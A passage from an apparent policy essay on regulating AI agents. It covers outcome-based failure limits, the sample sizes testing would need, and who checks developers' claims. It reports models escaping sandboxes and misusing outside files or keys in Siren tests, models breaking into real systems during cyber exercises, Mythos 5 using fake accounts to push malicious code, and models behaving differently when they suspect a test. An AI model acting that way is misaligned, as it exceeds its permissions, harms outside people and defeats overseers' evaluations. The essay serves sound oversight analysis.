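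Lists of required controls do go out of date, but some controls last longer than others. Hadfield argues that AI is so complex and opaque, and advancing so fast, that it is "almost impossible to specify in any detail" what developers should do. Singapore revised its framework within four months, partly to cover new protocols that agents use to buy things. An old list can also do harm if companies stop looking for dangers that aren't on it. But companies were limiting access, keeping logs and requiring two signatures on large payments long before they had AI agents, so rules about these basic controls should last much longer than rules about how to train a model or which test it must pass.

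### Britain's reliance on existing law

British regulators have not adopted a list of required controls. On 30 October 2026, the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications published a joint statement on personal AI agents, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing law applies to these agents and does not prescribe a fixed set of controls.

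Under this approach, a company can't escape responsibility by giving its agent more freedom. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the data protection regulator had already warned companies that they must protect personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously. The law doesn't have to define an agent, and a new design doesn't create a loophole. But a general duty gives a small company little help in deciding which permissions to remove, and a regulator may learn of a mistake only after customers have lost money.

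In April, MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported that firms wanted something in between, with outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. The regulators have since become more specific. On 16 November they wrote to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Two weeks later the financial regulator said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers and gave examples of good and poor practice, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). Firms that want certainty may start to treat those examples as a checklist, much as English builders treated Approved Document B as the law.

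## Testing an agent against an outcome target: Claude Mythos 5.2

An inspector can check an agent's permissions and test its stop button without learning how often the agent does harm. An outcome target would limit that rate directly, but someone would have to measure the rate. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with test results that seem to be the right kind of measurement. They are good evidence that the model behaves better than an earlier one, but they fall far short of showing that it meets a limit.

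Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### What the 3.1 per cent measures

Agents often work inside a **sandbox**, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have flaws that let an agent get past these limits, and Anthropic tests what its models do when they find one. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox, such as a file or a login key, 3.1 per cent of the time. The earlier Mythos 5 did so 39 per cent of the time.

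For Mythos 5.2, that is about 56 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, chance could move the figure by about 0.8 percentage points either way. The fall from 39 per cent is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but a buyer can't conclude anything from the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at 3.3 per cent.

Anthropic has described a similar test, Siren, in more detail. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) give a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and place something useful for the task outside it. The model never gets permission to leave. Some scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline. In *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, 杨 (2026) reports that a second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first, so the model can't reach any real system.

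Siren's results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's newest models, including Mythos 5.2, reached outside their sandboxes or tried to in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They used what they found in ways that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of scenarios, compared with 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. A regulator who banned agents from leaving their sandboxes would count the first kind of failure, while one who banned "serious" failures might count the second, or only the cases where somebody got hurt.

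The rate at which Mythos 5.2 does harm in ordinary use is roughly the product of three numbers: how often a task offers a way out of the sandbox, how often the model misuses it, and how often that misuse hurts anyone. The tests measure only the second. Suppose the model misuses 3.1 per cent of the openings it encounters. That would mean about three incidents in 100,000 tasks if one real task in 1,000 offered an opening, and about 310 if one in ten did. Anthropic built the Siren scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the safeguards in its products, and both choices probably make the results look worse than ordinary use.

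The tests leave out other kinds of failure too. A payment agent that never leaves its sandbox can still pay a forged invoice.

Monitoring real use comes closer to what a regulator would want. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some unwanted actions by its models had occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. With 100 completions per task, a rate of 0.01 per cent could mean a failure in nearly 1 per cent of tasks. A regulator would therefore have to specify whether a target applied to completions or to tasks.

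### A limit of one failure in 10,000 tasks

Suppose a regulator allowed an agent one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. Under the 3/*p* rule from the section on self-driving vehicles, the agent would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure to give 95 per cent confidence that it met the limit. Anthropic's tests are much too small for this. Even a perfect score in 1,800 scenarios would show only that the failure rate on scenarios like those was below about one in 600.

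A rule of no failures in 30,000 tasks would also reject many good agents. A longer test that allowed a few failures would be just as strict with an agent at the limit and much fairer to one well below it:

| Agent's true failure rate | Chance of no failures in 30,000 tasks | Chance of three or fewer failures in 77,500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 46% |
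| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 99% |

Running the tasks may be fairly cheap if they are short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 for each million tokens the model reads and $40 for each million it writes. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) If the payment agent read 50,000 tokens and wrote 5,000 for each invoice, 30,000 invoices would cost $18,000. Anthropic also advertises the model for engineering work that lasts days. Such a task might use $60 of tokens, so 30,000 of these tasks would cost $1.8 million.

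People would probably cost more, because somebody has to write 30,000 realistic tasks and then decide whether the agent failed each one. If an engineer needed half an hour to check each result, that would take 15,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. A second AI model could check the results faster, but it would miss some failures. If it detected only half of them, the regulator would need 60,000 tasks for the same confidence.

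The tester would have to repeat all of this for each new version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is dated 9 June, so the company went from Mythos 5 to 5.2 in five months, with 5.1 in between. It released Opus 5.5 just 48 days before Mythos 5.2. A test of 30,000 tasks would take 30 of those days if each task took a day and the tester ran 1,000 at a time.

A new version that looks like an improvement still needs full retesting, because models don't improve evenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Opus 5.5, records that in long conversations the model handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but questions about surveillance and influence operations worse. 杨 reports that Anthropic hasn't fully established why its newer models do better on Siren, so nobody can be sure the next one will keep the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk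 Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in behaviour as models grow larger among the limitations of its assessment.

A target also needs a number that everyone knows beforehand. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe Siren as a way to find worrying behaviour and decide what to do about it. That leaves the company free to decide what score is good enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about another part of the release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold for biology, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it.

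### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The figure of 30,000 is based on four assumptions that are doubtful for agents: that the tasks are independent, that they resemble real work, that the agent tested is the agent in use, and that somebody notices every failure.

Siren shows why test results may not be independent. Its 1,700 or so scenarios share 26 weakened sandboxes, with about 65 scenarios for each. A model that mishandles one sandbox will probably mishandle it in many of the 65. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. If *m* is 65 and *ρ* is a modest 0.1, the divisor is about 7.4, and 1,700 scenarios give about as much information as 230 independent ones. If the payment agent's test were built the same way, it would need roughly 220,000 tasks instead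 of 30,000.

Failures can also cluster in real use. A fraudster who finds a hidden instruction that fools one copy of the payment agent can send the same invoice to every company that uses the agent. A random sample of last year's invoices would not include this attack, because nobody had thought of it yet.

The third assumption fails because small changes to an agent's instructions can change its behaviour a lot. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its limits made the models 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside it. Removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed it by at most six points.

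The result therefore applies only to the model with the instructions and tools used in the test, much as a pass in the English wall test applied only to the wall on the rig. A developer could test a carefully instructed agent and sell it to a company that then tells it to do whatever it takes. The regulator would have to test each company's setup or forbid companies from changing the parts that affect the result. With three measures combined (the rules, a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and an automatic check on each action), five of the six models never misused outside material. That is impressive for measures that take little effort, but no failures in 1,700 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of one in 600.

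Failures can be hard to notice even for a company that is looking for them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the tests to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A regulator that closed its count in July would have recorded three incidents instead of four.

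### Right once, or right every time

A test can also overstate an agent's reliability by giving it each problem only once. Suppose an agent handles 97 per cent of the cases in a test correctly on a single try. If its errors are random, it will get the same case right five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time (0.97^5). If it always fails on the same 3 per cent of cases, it will get the other 97 per cent right every time, however often the tester repeats them.

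The difference matters to people who write rules for agents because a company can avoid giving an agent the types of task it always fails, but can't plan around errors that happen only some of the time.

An official could look for such errors by giving the payment agent several versions of one forged invoice, with slightly different layouts and wording, and counting a pass only if the agent refused every version. This wouldn't reduce the 30,000 tasks, because testing five versions of one forgery is not the same as testing five different forgeries.

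### Volkswagen's cars on the road

Models often suspect that they are being tested, and cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic should report how much this changes their behaviour. Car regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected the American laboratory emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation.

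Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap the year before. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) describes how they fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that cars could meet it on the road.

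After road measurements revealed excess pollution, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update the software. California's officials tested the cars again and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after regulators said they would not certify the next year's diesel models for sale without an explanation.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, while a model might behave differently in a test without anyone intending it. The researchers' method is still useful. They measured the same thing on the road as in the laboratory and compared the results. A regulator could ask a developer to do this with agents by counting one kind of failure in tests and in monitored use. A large gap would show that the test score couldn't be trusted, though it wouldn't reveal the cause.

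Outsiders would find this harder to do with agents than with cars. Anyone can rent a Volkswagen and drive it or pay to use Fable 5.2, but only Anthropic and its customers can see what the model does for other people. Much of the evidence exists, because Anthropic normally keeps data from Fable users for 30 days for safety monitoring. But that data contains customers' private work, so an outside assessor would need strict rules about who could read it.

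Realistic tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. That is sensible, but it makes the tests less realistic, since many agents work with internet access.

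### Who does the checking

Anthropic produced most of the figures in this section about its own models, but outsiders have already helped improve them. Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts, and through them the fourth break-in, only because they were gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Outside review also gave the public a second explanation of why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI differed on whether the cause was better training or the models noticing the test.

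In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

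A June 2026 American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet within weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI had limited the release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

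A fourth possibility comes from Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the register of agents in the last section, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and governments would check whether each regulator's clients met the outcomes.

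| Checker | Who chooses it | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee can | Its own reports, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Their own reports, with redactions and possible delays |
| US government | The government | Models up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees | Its own decision; it has released little |
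| Licensed private regulator | The AI company, from a licensed list | Whatever its licence and contract require | Whatever the law requires |

The officials are the most independent of these checkers, since Anthropic and OpenAI can't replace them, but the public learns little from their work. METR depends on Anthropic for access but can still publish findings that Anthropic might dislike. In September, for example, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. Mowshowitz cited that estimate when he disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating research. He may be wrong about the threshold, but without METR's estimate he would have had to rely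 on Anthropic's own account.

Rights to publish matter less if an assessment's scope is too narrow. San Francisco's peer reviewers examined the Millennium Tower's structure but not its soil. Similarly, an assessor of AI models could report honestly on sandboxes and say nothing about forged invoices. OpenAI has the advantage of several assessors, who can examine different things. But METR works at both companies, which suggests that experienced assessors are scarce, as the most qualified building inspectors were in England. The government's thirty-day period is also short, since running 30,000 day-long tasks, 1,000 at a time, would fill it before anyone had judged the results.

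Hadfield and Clark's proposal would help with the problem of small samples. A single company might take years to run enough tasks to show that it met a limit of one failure in 10,000. A private regulator with 100 clients, each running 10,000 tasks a month, would oversee a million tasks a month, with about 100 failures if its clients were exactly at the limit. The government could tell a good regulator from a bad one fairly quickly, provided the clients reported their failures. But clients would have a reason to hide them, since every report would count against the regulator they had chosen. Even 100 clients would also be too few to test for disasters that might happen once in a decade.

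The weakness is that companies could shop around for a lenient regulator. New Zealand's developers could choose between councils and private certifiers, and standards fell. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government can withdraw a regulator's licence, but New Zealand's regulator was poorly placed to do this because it had not vetted the certifiers properly. Even a well-informed government may find the threat hard to carry out. If it closed a regulator with half the market, it would have to find new oversight for all of that regulator's clients at once. If the other regulators had no spare staff, officials would be under pressure to leave the licence in place.
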